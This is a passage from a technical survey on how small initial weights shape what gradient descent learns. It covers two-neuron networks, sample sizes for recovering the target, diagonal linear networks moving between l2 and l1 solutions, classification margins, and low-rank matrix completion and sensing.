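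The experiments support the first theorem well. Zhao and colleagues trained the network five times, with different seeds and scales, on six examples at a learning rate of 0.01. They rescaled the second neuron each time to keep C₁/C₂ at 0.5. After the time shift, the loss curves and the weight paths coincided. The same happened with 500 inputs and 500 examples.

### Four hundred random starts

Zhao and colleagues tested which family training reaches by running 400 seeds at a scale of 10^−8, with six evenly spaced examples, a learning rate of 0.05 and a million steps. The runs converged to exact solutions. Training ended in the shared family when the ratio |C₁/C₂| was between about 0.74 and 1.35, and in the switched-off family otherwise.

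If C₁ = C₂, the two neurons stay identical along the limiting path, and each ends with half of the target's output weight. If one C is zero, that neuron stays at zero and the other learns the target alone. For ratios in between, the endpoints lie on a curve. The endpoint should move continuously with the ratio, so the switch at 0.74 should occur where the two families meet, with one neuron pointing in the target's direction but contributing nothing.

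For independent normal weights, the chance that |C₁/C₂| lies between the two boundaries, 0.74 and 1.35, is (2/π)(arctan 1.35 − arctan 0.74). About 19% of starts therefore lead to the shared family, and making the initial weights smaller does not change that percentage.

### From two examples to six

With six examples, the ratio affects only which copy of the target the network finds, but with fewer it can determine whether the network finds the target at all. Zhao and colleagues tested this with five random sets of normally distributed inputs, a learning rate of 0.5 and initial weights with a standard deviation (not variance) of 10^−20. They counted a test error below 10^−8 as recovery.

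| Examples | Usual dimension of the set of exact fits | Separated families | Small starts that recovered the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | None | None |
| 3 | 3 | None | Only ratios of 0 and 1 |
| 4 | 2 | Switched-off | A range of ratios for some input sets, none for others |
| 5 | 1 | Both | All for some input sets, but not for others |
| 6 | 0 | Both | All |

Each example adds one equation for the six weights, so n examples usually leave a set of exact fits with 6 − n dimensions. With three examples, that set is three-dimensional, and both the line and the plane are surrounded by weights that fit the data but give wrong outputs elsewhere. The plane can be separated from these wrong fits only once the set has two dimensions, which takes four examples, and the line only once it has one, which takes five.

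Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*, call a family separated when some neighbourhood of it contains no other exact fits. The number of examples this takes is its separation sample size. They prove that every such family has a threshold, for a class of smooth activations that leaves out tanh but includes almost any horizontal shift of it. Their own example, with two exponential neurons and six parameters, has the same thresholds of 4 and 5. (One sentence in the paper by Zhao and colleagues swaps the two numbers, but its table has them the right way round.)

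Recovery fails with two examples because infinitely many single neurons fit two points. With three examples, a ratio of 0 or 1 reduces the network to a single neuron with three parameters, which three examples can determine. But a random draw has zero probability of giving exactly 0 or 1, so the optimistic sample size is attainable here only if the starting weights are deliberately chosen to give one of those ratios.

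With four examples, separation removes the wrong fits near the switched-off family, but it doesn't guarantee that a path from zero leads to that family. For some input sets, no run from small initial weights recovered the target. With five examples, both families are separated, but some runs ended at wrong fits elsewhere. With six examples, there are as many examples as parameters, and every exact fit is the target.

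Smaller initial weights still gave lower test error on average in a separate experiment with evenly spaced inputs and 100 seeds at each scale. The effect was clearest with three and four examples. So small initial weights can bring the network close to the target even when exact recovery has probability zero.

Anyone repeating these runs should check how the loss is normalised. Zhao and colleagues define it as a sum over examples, but their learning rate of 0.5 makes more sense if the code averaged it instead. For six evenly spaced inputs, the largest curvature of the summed loss in the shared family is at least 7.3, which makes gradient descent unstable at learning rates above about 0.28.

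### More inputs and more neurons

The same count works with three inputs, where the two-neuron network has ten parameters. The shared family is still a line, so it needs nine examples. The idle neuron has four free weights, so the switched-off family needs six. The optimistic sample size is five. Zhao and colleagues found that all their small starts recovered the target with nine or more examples. With six to eight, some starts with ratios near 0 failed.

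Those failures occur because separation holds at almost every point of the switched-off family, but not where the idle neuron's weights are all zero. A ratio near 0 leaves the weights close to that point. There, a small change in the output weight has no effect by itself, because the neuron's output is also zero, and other exact fits lie arbitrarily close. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the optimistic and separation sample sizes are both lower bounds, so recovery fails below them and may still fail at them.

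Width is a bigger problem, because wider networks need more examples to separate the switched-off family. In a network with m neurons and one input, each of the m − 1 idle neurons has two free weights out of three, so the family needs 3m − 2(m − 1) = m + 2 examples. At width 1,000 that is 1,002 examples, although the optimistic sample size is still three.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments with wide networks are consistent with this account. They trained 1,000 neurons with the activation x/(1 + x²) on six examples, in four runs with different seeds and scales but the same imbalance ratios. The weight paths again coincided. This confirms the first theorem at large width but doesn't test recovery, because the labels came from a neuron with a different activation, tanh. In another experiment, they trained tanh networks of several widths on three examples at a scale of 10^−20, using a single seed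 for each width. Only the neurons with the largest |C| grew large, and Zhao and colleagues describe the test error as low, not zero.

By the same count, the 300-neuron tanh network that Zhang and colleagues trained, described in the previous section, would have needed 318 examples for separation, yet it came close to recovery with about 21. Separation cannot explain that result. More likely, most neurons stayed too small to affect the function much.

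### The slow final approach

Extra neurons can also slow training. Suppose the two neurons in the shared family have slightly different values of w, one too high and one too low, so that their errors cancel to first order. If the gap is δ, the function is wrong by about δ² and the loss is about δ⁴. Gradient flow then closes the gap at a rate proportional to δ³, so the loss falls only as 1/t². Near a typical point of the switched-off family, the loss grows as the square of the distance from the family, so training converges exponentially. Luo and colleagues prove this contrast between exponential and slower convergence for their class of activations.

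Convergence was so slow for two of the five evenly spaced training sets that Zhao and colleagues stopped at a training loss of 10^−8 instead of 10^−15.

Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, proved a similar slowdown for ReLU. Their student network has n neurons with output weights fixed at 1 and learns from a teacher with one neuron. The loss is averaged over all normally distributed inputs instead of a finite training set. It falls exponentially when n = 1, but only as T^−3 after T steps when n is at least 2 and the random initial weights are small. They proved the upper bound for gradient descent and the matching lower bound for gradient flow.

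When two ReLU neurons are separated by a small angle δ, the inputs that activate only one of them form a wedge containing a fraction of about δ of all inputs. The error there is about δ, so the loss is about δ³. The angle shrinks at a rate proportional to δ², so δ falls as 1/t and the loss as 1/t³, which explains the exponent. Cutting the loss by another factor of 1,000 takes about ten times as long as the whole run so far.

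The slowdown depends on the constant learning rate. Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang (2024), in *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth*, alternate many short steps with one long step. The length of the long step is the remaining loss divided by the squared gradient. For two student neurons, this method restores nearly exponential convergence. The guarantee holds only near a solution, and the long step requires knowing the lowest possible loss, which is zero when the network can express the target.

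### ReLU neurons with correlated inputs

Training on a finite set of examples can avoid the slowdown altogether. In *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network*, Chistikov, Englert and Lazić (2023) studied a student network of any width learning from a single teacher ReLU neuron, with every training input at an angle of less than 45° to the teacher's weights. The student starts balanced, meaning that the absolute value of each neuron's output weight equals the length of its input-weight vector. They also assume that there are at least as many examples as input dimensions, and that at least one neuron with a positive output weight responds to some example at the start. The other conditions mostly exclude exact coincidences in the data.

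In the first phase of training, the active neurons with positive output weights turn towards γ, the same label-weighted sum of the inputs that appears in the tanh calculation. Those with negative output weights turn away from every example and switch off. The aligned neurons then grow and turn towards the teacher while staying aligned with each other. Chistikov and colleagues prove that the loss goes to zero exponentially fast after the network leaves the neighbourhood of zero. As the initial scale goes to zero, the final network tends to one in which every nonzero neuron is a positive multiple of the teacher, so the matrix of input weights has rank 1.

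Exponential convergence doesn't contradict Xu and Du. Once every neuron in the bundle responds to every training input, the network is linear on the training set. Small angles between neurons then don't increase the loss, so training can reach zero loss without aligning them fully. The angles generally remain at any fixed initial scale, so recovery is exact only in the limit as that scale goes to zero. But recovery in this limit takes only as many examples as input dimensions, the fewest that could determine the teacher, and doesn't depend on the imbalance ratio happening to be favorable.

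The proof requires an initial scale of at most n^(−108n) for n examples. For ten examples, that is 10^−1080, far below the smallest positive number that double precision can hold. Chistikov and colleagues used much larger scales in their experiments, from 16 down to about 10^−8. They trained 200 neurons by gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, with between 4 and 1,024 inputs. Smaller scales led to smaller angles between the active neurons at the end of training, even though some inputs were more than 45° from the teacher.

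### Smallest rank and smallest norm

Chistikov and colleagues show that small initial weights do not always lead to the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. For data with as many examples as inputs, they derive a condition on the angles in the data that determines whether the solutions with the smallest norm are exactly the rank-1 solutions or include none of them.

Three examples are enough to see the difference. Let the teacher be (0, 0, 1) and the inputs (−0.5, 0.5, 1), (0.5, 0.5, 1) and (0, 0.6, 1), so every label is 1. Multiply each neuron's input weights by its output weight to get a single vector. For balanced neurons, the sum of squared weights is twice the total length of these vectors. The rank-1 solution has a total length of 1. Now use two neurons with the vectors

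(0.04, 0.2, 0.88) and (−0.08, 0, 0)

The first gives 0.96, 1 and 1 on the three inputs. The second adds the missing 0.04 on the first input and gives 0 on the other two. The total length is only 0.983, yet the network fits every example.

It does not recover the teacher, however. On the input (0, 1, 0) it outputs 0.2, where the teacher outputs 0. So for these data, a procedure that minimised the norm would learn the wrong function, while a bias towards rank 1 finds the right one. (The theorem about training excludes data this symmetric, but a tiny shift of the inputs satisfies its conditions without changing the comparison.)

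Minimum norm better predicts where gradient descent ends when the input vectors are nearly orthogonal. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed one or two ReLU neurons on random data with far more input dimensions than examples. Gradient descent ended close to the minimum-norm solution but not exactly at it. If all d input dimensions have equal variance, the distance is of order √(n/d), where n is the number of examples.

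Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, followed the whole training path for exactly orthogonal inputs as the initial scale goes to zero. The loss drops in sudden steps, and a new neuron grows at each one. The random start again matters in the limit, because each neuron can fit only examples on which it is active at the start, and these examples determine how fast it grows. Unless the width is exponential in the number of examples, training usually does not reach the minimum norm, but Town and colleagues prove that the squared norm stays within a constant factor of its minimum.

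## Sparse regression with a two-layer linear model: an exact formula for the effect of scale

In the two-neuron network, the ratio between the initial weights affected the outcome however small the weights were. In a simpler two-layer model that ratio stops mattering as the weights shrink, and one formula gives the end point of training at every initialisation scale. Woodworth and colleagues derived it for a model with d inputs,

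f(x) = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, with βᵢ = pᵢ² − mᵢ²

This model is a diagonal linear network, a two-layer network in which each hidden unit connects to a single input. Each unit would normally have two weights, but if they start equal in size they stay equal, so a single squared weight can replace their product. Each coefficient is then a difference of two squares. The model can express exactly the same functions as ordinary linear regression, and only the path that training takes through those functions is different. All 2d weights start at the same value α, so every coefficient starts at zero whatever α is.

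### From multiplicative growth to a penalty

Take the loss to be half the sum of squared errors, and let eₙ be the label of example n minus the model's output. Write gᵢ for the sum of eₙxₙᵢ over the examples, where xₙᵢ is the i-th input of example n. Gradient flow then gives

dpᵢ/dt = 2gᵢpᵢ and dmᵢ/dt = −2gᵢmᵢ

Each weight grows or shrinks at a percentage rate, and both weights of a coefficient have the same rate with opposite signs. Let zᵢ be four times the integral of gᵢ over the whole of training. The weights end at pᵢ = αe^(zᵢ/2) and mᵢ = αe^(−zᵢ/2), so

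βᵢ = α²(e^(zᵢ) − e^(−zᵢ)) = 2α² sinh(zᵢ)

Each zᵢ is a weighted sum of the i-th inputs, zᵢ = Σₙ νₙxₙᵢ, where the weight νₙ is four times the integral of example n's error. The zᵢ are not independent, because all d coefficients share the same weights, one per example. Calculating the weights would require following the whole run, but the argument depends only on their existence.

Now suppose that training ends at the exact fit with the smallest value of some penalty Q(β). At such a point, no change of coefficients that preserves the fit can lower Q to first order. This means that the slopes of Q must themselves be a weighted sum of the inputs, ∂Q/∂βᵢ = Σₙ λₙxₙᵢ for some numbers λₙ. Solving the equation for βᵢ gives arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) = Σₙ νₙxₙᵢ, which has the same form. The two conditions agree if

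∂Q/∂βᵢ = arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²)

and integrating this gives the penalty:

Q_α(β) = α² Σᵢ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(s) = 2 − √(4 + s²) + s·arcsinh(s/2)

Because arcsinh is increasing, Q_α is convex and has only one minimum among the exact fits. If gradient flow fits the data, it must end at that minimum.

The formula is exact only for gradient flow. With finite steps, *Mind the Drift* (2026) describes a similar penalty whose effective starting scale depends on the training path. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) gives conditions on the step size for networks of any depth.

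### The two limits

In the kernel regime, where α is large, every βᵢ/α² is small and q(s) is close to s²/4. The penalty is then proportional to the sum of squared coefficients, so training ends at the exact fit with the smallest l2 norm, as it does in ordinary linear regression started from zero.

When α is small, a coefficient stays negligible until |zᵢ| comes close to ln(1/α²), where α²e^(|zᵢ|) reaches ordinary size. If |zᵢ| went far beyond that value, the coefficient would be enormous. Dividing every zᵢ by ln(1/α²) therefore gives a number close to +1 for positive coefficients, close to −1 for negative ones, and somewhere between for those still near zero. These are the optimality conditions for minimizing the l1 norm, |β₁| + … + |β_d|.

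The l1 norm favours sparse solutions, in which most coefficients are zero, because shrinking a coefficient by a given amount reduces the norm equally however small the coefficient already is. The l2 penalty flattens out near zero, so removing the last trace of a coefficient barely reduces the penalty.

For the same reason, the relative sizes of the starting weights hardly matter when α is small enough. If coefficient i starts from weights of size αcᵢ, its threshold becomes ln(1/α²) − ln(cᵢ²). The second term becomes negligible relative to the first as α shrinks, but only slowly. At α = 10^−4 the first term is 18.4, and starting one coefficient's weights ten times larger lowers its threshold by 4.6, a quarter of the total. For large α the penalty becomes the sum of βᵢ²/cᵢ², up to a constant, so the relative sizes have their full effect.

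### A single example with two coefficients

Take one training example, the input (1, 2) with label 1. The exact fits are all the pairs with β₁ + 2β₂ = 1. Since z₂ = 2z₁, the formula leaves one unknown:

2α²(sinh z₁ + 2 sinh 2z₁) = 1

Solving it numerically gives the end point for each scale.

| Starting weights α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.199 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 | 0.158 | 0.421 |
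| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.467 |
| 0.01 | 0.0070 | 0.4965 |
| 10^−4 | 0.00007 | 0.49996 |
| Limit of zero | 0 | 0.5 |

The l2 solution makes the coefficients proportional to their inputs. The l1 solution sets β₁ to zero and uses only β₂, because each unit of β₂ contributes twice as much to the output as a unit of β₁.

The row for α = 0.01 can be checked by hand. The square p₂² has to grow from 0.0001 to about 0.5, a factor of 5,000. The square p₁² grows at half the percentage rate, because its input is half as large, so it grows only by a factor of √5,000, or about 71, to 0.0071. Smaller starting weights have to grow by a larger factor before the model fits the data, which widens the gap between a fast coefficient and a slow one.

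In a model that is linear in its weights, gradient flow finds the exact fit nearest to the starting weights. Woodworth and colleagues show that this is not true of the two-layer model, except in the limits of large and small α. For α = 0.01, the nearest exact fit in this example has β₁ of about 0.0003, about a twentieth of the value that training reaches. The nearest fit approaches the l1 solution faster as α shrinks, so a calculation based on distance would overestimate how large the starting weights can be if training is to end near that solution.

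### Fewer examples for sparse targets

Suppose only r of the d coefficients in the target are nonzero. With random, normally distributed inputs, the l1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples to come close to the target, while the l2 solution needs on the order of d. With d = 1,000 and r = 5, r log d is about 35.

The l2 solution does badly because it is always a weighted sum of the training inputs. With N examples in d dimensions, it can match only the part of the target that lies in the span of those inputs, which on average accounts for N/d of the target's squared length. With 100 examples in 1,000 dimensions, it misses about 90% of the squared length.

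Woodworth and colleagues simulated this problem with nonzero coefficients of 1/√r, which gives the target a squared length of 1, and with label noise of variance 0.01. Test error fell as α shrank. For each number of examples, they looked for the largest α that brought test error down to 0.025. Near the minimum number of examples that the l1 solution needs, α had to be extremely small, but with slightly more examples a much larger α was enough. Zhang and colleagues found the same tradeoff between scale and sample size in their toy and matrix tasks, and in this problem the formula for Q_α explains it.

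Gradient descent also stays near zero longer when α is smaller, so Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest scale that still generalises. Their experiment on the MNIST handwritten digits supports this. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 5,000 hidden units by mini-batch gradient descent and multiplied a standard initialisation by different factors. Every network fitted the training set perfectly, but test error was about 1.4% for factors up to 2 and about 2.4% for factors of 50 or more. Leaving the kernel regime reduced test error, but going below the standard scale brought no visible gain. MNIST has 60,000 training examples, far more than in the data-poor settings where tiny weights are worthwhile.

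### How small the weights must be

Woodworth and colleagues also proved how far α must go to come within a given margin of each limit. For the l2 solution, they guarantee a squared norm within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum if

α ≥ √(2(1 + ε)(1 + 2/ε)‖β‖₂)

where ‖β‖₂ is the norm of the l2 solution. For the l1 solution, they guarantee a norm within the same factor of the minimum if α is below both

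exp(−d/(ε‖β‖₁)) and (2(1 + ε)‖β‖₁)^(−(2+ε)/(2ε))

where ‖β‖₁ is the norm of the l1 solution. The first requirement is polynomial in 1/ε and the second is exponential. In the problem with 1,000 inputs, 5 nonzero coefficients and 100 examples, a margin of 10% requires an α of only about 4 for l2. The guarantee for l1 starts at about 10^−1942, which no ordinary computer arithmetic can represent.

These conditions are sufficient, and the l1 condition is very pessimistic. In the two-coefficient example, it requires α below 4 × 10^−18 to bring the l1 norm within 10% of its minimum, but the exact solution is already that close at α = 0.157. Woodworth and colleagues did prove that for Q_α to rank all vectors as the l1 norm does, within a factor 1 + ε, α must be below d^(−1/4 − 1/(8ε)). With 1,000 inputs, that is about 3 × 10^−5 for ε = 0.1 and 10^−38 for ε = 0.01. This bound covers all possible vectors,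 but training on a particular data set compares only those that fit the data.

Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, settled how fast training approaches the l1 solution on a fixed data set. They assume that this solution is unique, and prove upper and lower bounds showing that the distance to it shrinks in proportion to

α^(2(1−ϱ))

(In the paper, α is the starting size of the squared weights, so the exponent there is 1 − ϱ.) Any change to the coefficients that leaves all the training outputs the same makes some zero coefficients nonzero, which adds to the l1 norm, and may shrink those that were already nonzero, which reduces it. The constant ϱ is the largest possible ratio of this reduction to this addition, so it depends on the data. It is always below 1, because otherwise such a change would lead to another solution with an equal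 or smaller l1 norm.

In the two-coefficient example, raising β₁ by 2 lowers β₂ by 1, so ϱ is 1/2 and the distance is proportional to α. The upper bound gives an l1 distance of 1.06α for small α, which matches the numerical solutions exactly. So on a fixed problem the distance shrinks as a power of α, much faster than the rate in the general guarantee, unless ϱ is close to 1.

Noise pushes ϱ towards 1. Matt and Stöger took 60 random examples with 300 inputs and 5 nonzero coefficients, and computed the minimisers of the penalty directly instead of training a network. Without noise, the distance to the l1 solution fell quickly as α shrank. When the noise was 3% to 40% of the length of the label vector, the distance fell much more slowly. An exact fit has to reproduce the noise as well as the signal, which takes many more nonzero coefficients. This creates more ways to trade one coefficient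 against another with little increase in the l1 norm. At a noise level of 3%, the two-layer model had still not matched the l1 solution's accuracy when the starting weights were about 3 × 10^−4.

### Deeper versions of the model

Woodworth and colleagues also analysed βᵢ = pᵢ^D − mᵢ^D, which corresponds to D layers. The limits are again l2 for large α and l1 for small α, but with three or more layers the scale needed to approximate the l1 norm is polynomial in the accuracy, not exponential. Matt and Stöger prove that in this case the distance to the l1 solution shrinks in proportion to the starting size of the coefficients, α^D, whatever ϱ is. When ϱ is near 1, the distance can still be large because the constant of proportionality is very large.

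When the two-coefficient example starts with pᵢ^D = 10^−4, two layers end with β₁ = 0.007 and three layers end with 0.0006. The three-layer weights start at 0.046 and the two-layer weights at 0.01, so the deeper network gets closer to the sparse solution from larger weights. In Matt and Stöger's noisy experiment, networks with three or more layers also matched the accuracy of the l1 solution from larger starts. But the deeper network escapes from zero more slowly. By the formulas for chains of equal weights, the escape would take about 22 units of time with three layers and 4.6 with two.

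Depth also makes the random starting ratios matter again. In *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied deep diagonal networks whose layers have separate weights. They prove that, as the initial scale goes to zero, training minimises a weighted l1 norm, which penalises each coefficient at its own rate, with separate rates for positive and negative values. These rates depend on the random start only when the network has three or more layers.

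The outcome depends on how long each coefficient takes to leave zero. When a coefficient is the product of three nearly equal positive weights of size a, this time is inversely proportional to a times the strength of the signal. In the example with input (1, 2), β₂ has twice the signal of β₁. But if the weights behind β₁ start more than twice as large as those behind β₂, β₁ leaves zero first and fits the example alone. The network then ends at (1, 0) instead of (0, 0.5), and shrinking all the weights together does not change that. With two layers, the time depends on the logarithm of the starting size, so a factor of two becomes negligible as the weights shrink.

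Zhao and colleagues also give an algorithm for the order in which coefficients appear. Each coefficient has a running total of its signal, the quantity gᵢ in the derivation above. When a total reaches its threshold, that coefficient becomes nonzero, and the network quickly refits the data using only the active coefficients, which cannot change sign during the refit. The refit changes the errors, so the totals continue at new rates until another coefficient reaches its threshold. The process stops when the fit is exact.

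### Unequal layers, many units and full connections

The two-layer formula above assumes that both layers start with weights of the same size. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues, 2021) removes this assumption. If the weights behind a coefficient start at sizes a and b in the two layers, the penalty keeps its form, with a² + b² in place of 2α². This sum is small only if both layers start small.

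For example, let a = 1 and b = 10^−6. Their product is a millionth, yet the model behaves as if both layers had started at 0.71. On the example with input (1, 2), it ends at about (0.197, 0.401), almost the l2 solution. The larger weight barely moves, and training fits the data by adjusting the smaller one, much as the chain uv did from its large start at (10, 0). For diagonal networks, this partly answers a question that Rawal and DeWeese's result left open. Making only one of the two layers small removes both the long slow phase near zero and the bias toward sparse solutions.

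Azulay and colleagues repeated the sparse regression experiment with 1,000 inputs, 5 nonzero coefficients and 100 examples, varying both the overall scale and the balance between the layers. They found that the test error stayed high even at very small scales when the layers were very unequal, and they recommend balanced layers.

Adding hidden units has a similar effect. Woodworth and colleagues considered a model in which each coefficient is a sum of k products of two weights. In the limit of large k, if the initial weights are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, this model behaves like the original with α = σ√(k/2). With 10,000 units per coefficient and σ = 0.01, the equivalent α is 0.71, again close to the kernel regime.

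The preference for sparse coefficients also depends on the diagonal connections. Azulay and colleagues prove that a two-layer linear network with full connections, where every hidden unit receives every input, learns the solution with the smallest l2 norm in the limit of vanishing initial weights. This fits the network's symmetry. Rotating the inputs and the first-layer weights together leaves the output unchanged, and random normal initial weights have the same distribution after rotation. The l1 norm changes under rotation, so it could not be what such a network minimizes. On the example with input (1, 2), a fully connected network ends at (0.2, 0.4) when its weights start near zero, while the diagonal network ends at (0, 0.5).

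### Classification

With squared loss, training stops once the model fits the labels, and the effect of the starting scale is then permanent. Classification usually uses a loss that never reaches zero. With labels +1 and −1, the exponential loss is the average of e^(−y f(x)) over the examples, and the model can always lower it by making its outputs larger. The logistic loss, the standard choice, behaves almost the same way once the examples are well fitted. With either loss, the coefficients grow without limit and only their direction converges.

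*Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) studies the two-layer diagonal model with this loss. For any starting scale, the final direction is the one with the largest l1 margin. This is the direction of the weights with the smallest l1 norm that give every example an output of the correct sign and a size of at least 1. From a large start, training first moves toward the corresponding l2 solution and leaves it only much later.

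The formula for Q_α suggests why. It depends on the coefficients only through βᵢ/α², apart from an overall factor, so increasing the coefficients has the same effect as reducing α². To reach a loss of ε, the outputs have to grow to about ln(1/ε). Under a condition on which examples lie closest to the boundary between the classes, Moroshko and colleagues prove that for large α the direction minimises the regression penalty with α² replaced by

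μ = α²/ln(1/ε)

Training therefore moves from the l2 solution towards the l1 solution as the loss falls, but the loss has to fall very far. In calculations on a toy problem with three examples and three inputs, training from α = 100 began to leave the l2 solution only when the loss reached about 10^−8700. Even from α = 1, it got close to the l1 solution only at a loss of about 10^−434. Following the paths that far required dividing each gradient by the loss, which keeps the steps from shrinking to nothing.

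The starting scale therefore still matters at losses that ordinary training reaches. For α = 0.1, the formula would put the same point at a loss of about 5 × 10^−5. This is an extrapolation, since the theorem covers only large α, but in the paper's simulations ln(1/ε) was also proportional to α² at small scales.

The rule that scale affects only the timing has exceptions. In one example, several directions shared the largest l1 margin, and the starting scale determined which of them training reached. With more than two layers, the eventual direction need not have the largest l1 margin. It relates instead to a penalty that favours sparsity even more strongly, the sum of |βᵢ|^(2/D), which can have several local minima. In one three-layer example, training from small initial weights converged to a local minimum.

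### Targets that are not sparse

If most of the target's coefficients are nonzero, r log d is no smaller than d, so a small start does not reduce the number of examples needed. A small start can also make the result worse. If the target in the two-coefficient example is (0.2, 0.4), a large start recovers it exactly, while a start near zero ends at (0, 0.5).

That target happens to suit the l2 solution, but the l1 solution also does worse on average over random targets. Suppose the target's coefficients are independent standard normal variables and the model again sees one noiseless example with input (1, 2). The l2 solution then has the lowest possible expected squared error in the coefficients, which is 1, compared with 1.25 for the l1 solution.

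With too few examples, training can fail to recover even a sparse target, as happened with the target x₂ in Zhang and colleagues' toy model. If the target here is (1, 0), training from near zero still ends at (0, 0.5). The squared error in the coefficients is then 1.25, compared with 0.8 for the l2 solution.

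## Completing low-rank matrices: learning one component at a time

A diagonal network that starts near zero tends to learn solutions with few nonzero coefficients. Training a product of two full weight matrices similarly tends to produce low-rank solutions, but it also has to find the directions in which the solution is simple.

Matrix completion, the task in the 4-by-4 experiment, can also predict how users would rate films. It is a special case of matrix sensing, where each example gives a weighted sum of all the entries of an unknown matrix, with known weights. In completion, one entry has weight 1 and the others have weight 0. Neither task can be solved without some assumption about the unknown matrix, usually that it has low rank.

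Any matrix is a sum of components s·uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1 and the singular value s > 0 is the component's strength. The u vectors of different components are at right angles to each other, and so are the v vectors. The rank is the number of components. The model AB with full-size factors can express every d-by-d matrix, so any preference for low rank has to come from training.

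### Why the strongest component grows first

Let G be the matrix of observed entries, with zeros in the missing positions, and let the loss be half the sum of squared errors. While the weights are tiny, AB is negligible and the errors are simply G. Gradient flow then gives

dA/dt = GBᵀ and dB/dt = AᵀG

For each component s·uvᵀ of G, this means

d(Aᵀu)/dt = s·Bv and d(Bv)/dt = s·Aᵀu

The sum of the vectors Aᵀu and Bv grows as e^(st) and their difference shrinks, just as in the chain of two weights. The matching component of AB is the inner product of Aᵀu and Bv, so it grows as e^(2st). The ratio of the strongest component to each of the others therefore grows exponentially. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) compares this to power iteration, which finds a matrix's top direction by repeatedly multiplying a random vector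 by the matrix.

The approximation fails once the strongest component reaches ordinary size. A fully observed diagonal target shows what happens next. Let the target have singular values 3 and 1, and let A and B both start at α times the identity matrix. The two components then evolve separately. If μ is a component's target value, its size σ satisfies

σ/(μ − σ) = e^(2μt) α²/(μ − α²)

When the larger component has reached 1.5, half its target, the smaller one is at about 1.44α^(4/3).

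| Starting weights α | Smaller component when the larger reaches 1.5 | Time when the larger is half grown | Time when the smaller is half grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 0.0031 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 10^−4 | 0.0000067 | 3.3 | 9.2 |

Both components start at α², so neither has a head start. When the larger one is halfway to its target, it is about 480 times the smaller one if α = 10^−2, and about 220,000 times if α = 10^−4. The smaller α also separates the two stages more cleanly. When the larger component reaches 99% of its target, the smaller one has reached 1.4% of its own from α = 10^−2, but only 0.003% from α = 10^−4. In the second case, the model is therefore almost exactly the best rank-1 approximation of the target for a while.

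Components of similar strength are much harder to separate. If the target values are 3 and 2.9, the weaker component has already reached 1.0 when the stronger reaches 1.5, even with α = 10^−4. Shrinking α to 10^−10 only lowers the weaker component's value at that point to 0.5.

When every entry is observed, all the components eventually grow, so their order doesn't affect the final matrix. With missing entries, training can fit the data before the weaker components have grown. Suppose the target has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), and the 1 is missing. With a zero in its place, G has singular values 4.83 and 0.83. The stronger component starts in the direction (0.92, 0.38), close to the target's direction, (0.89, 0.45). As it grows, the errors turn it towards the target, and it fits all three observed entries while the weaker component is still negligible. The result has rank 1, so the missing entry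 must be 2 × 2/4 = 1.

### A guarantee for matrix sensing

Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning*, proved a version of this account for gradient descent with finite steps. The target is a symmetric n-by-n matrix XXᵀ of rank r, and the model is UUᵀ, where U starts as a matrix of random normal entries multiplied by α. The largest singular value of X is ‖X‖, the smallest nonzero one is s, and κ is the ratio ‖X‖/s.

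The main assumption is a restricted isometry property. It requires the measurements to preserve the size of every low-rank matrix Z almost exactly:

(1 − δ)‖Z‖² ≤ average squared measurement of Z ≤ (1 + δ)‖Z‖²

where ‖Z‖² is the sum of squared entries. Two different low-rank matrices then cannot give nearly the same measurements. For full-size U, with n at least 2r, and up to constants that the theorem leaves unspecified, the conditions are:

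| Quantity | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Restricted isometry | Holds for all ranks up to 2r + 1, with δ at most of order κ^−4 r^−1/2 |
| Starting scale | α/‖X‖ at most of order (2κ²)^(−6κ²)/√(κn) and of order 1/(κ^7 n) |
| Learning rate η | At most of order κ^−4 ‖X‖^−2 |
| Number of steps | Of order ln(κ²‖X‖/α)/(ηs²) at most |

With high probability, the distance from UUᵀ to the target, divided by ‖X‖², is then at most of order

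n^(3/8) κ^(81/16) r^(1/8) (α/‖X‖)^(21/16)

Making α ten times smaller improves this bound by a factor of about 20 and adds only a fixed number of steps.

The condition on the scale is strict unless the target's components have similar strengths. If they are 3 and 1, κ² is 3 and the factor (2κ²)^(−6κ²) is about 10^−14. In the diagonal example, though, components of those strengths already separated well from α = 10^−4. As with the l1 guarantee for sparse regression, the proof requires far smaller weights than training seems to need. Wind (2023), in *Implicit Regularization Makes Overparameterized Asymmetric Matrix Sensing Robust to Perturbations*, proved a version for two separate factors that allows moderately small initial weights and also covers mini-batches.

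Stöger and Soltanolkotabi divide training into three phases. In the spectral phase, the leading directions of U line up with those estimated from the measurements, while U stays tiny. The length of this phase doesn't depend on α. Extra columns in U shorten it, because a larger random matrix is more likely to overlap well with the right directions. In the saddle-avoidance phase, the weakest of the target's r components grows geometrically to ordinary size in time proportional to ln(s/α). Local refinement then brings UUᵀ close to the target. All three phases take longer when s is small, because the weakest component determines how long each one lasts.

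On the order of nr²κ^8 random normal measurements are enough to satisfy the isometry condition. Methods that minimise the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) need a number of measurements proportional to r rather than r². Stöger and Soltanolkotabi point to numerical evidence that gradient descent also needs only the smaller number, and in 2022 they called proving this a major open problem.

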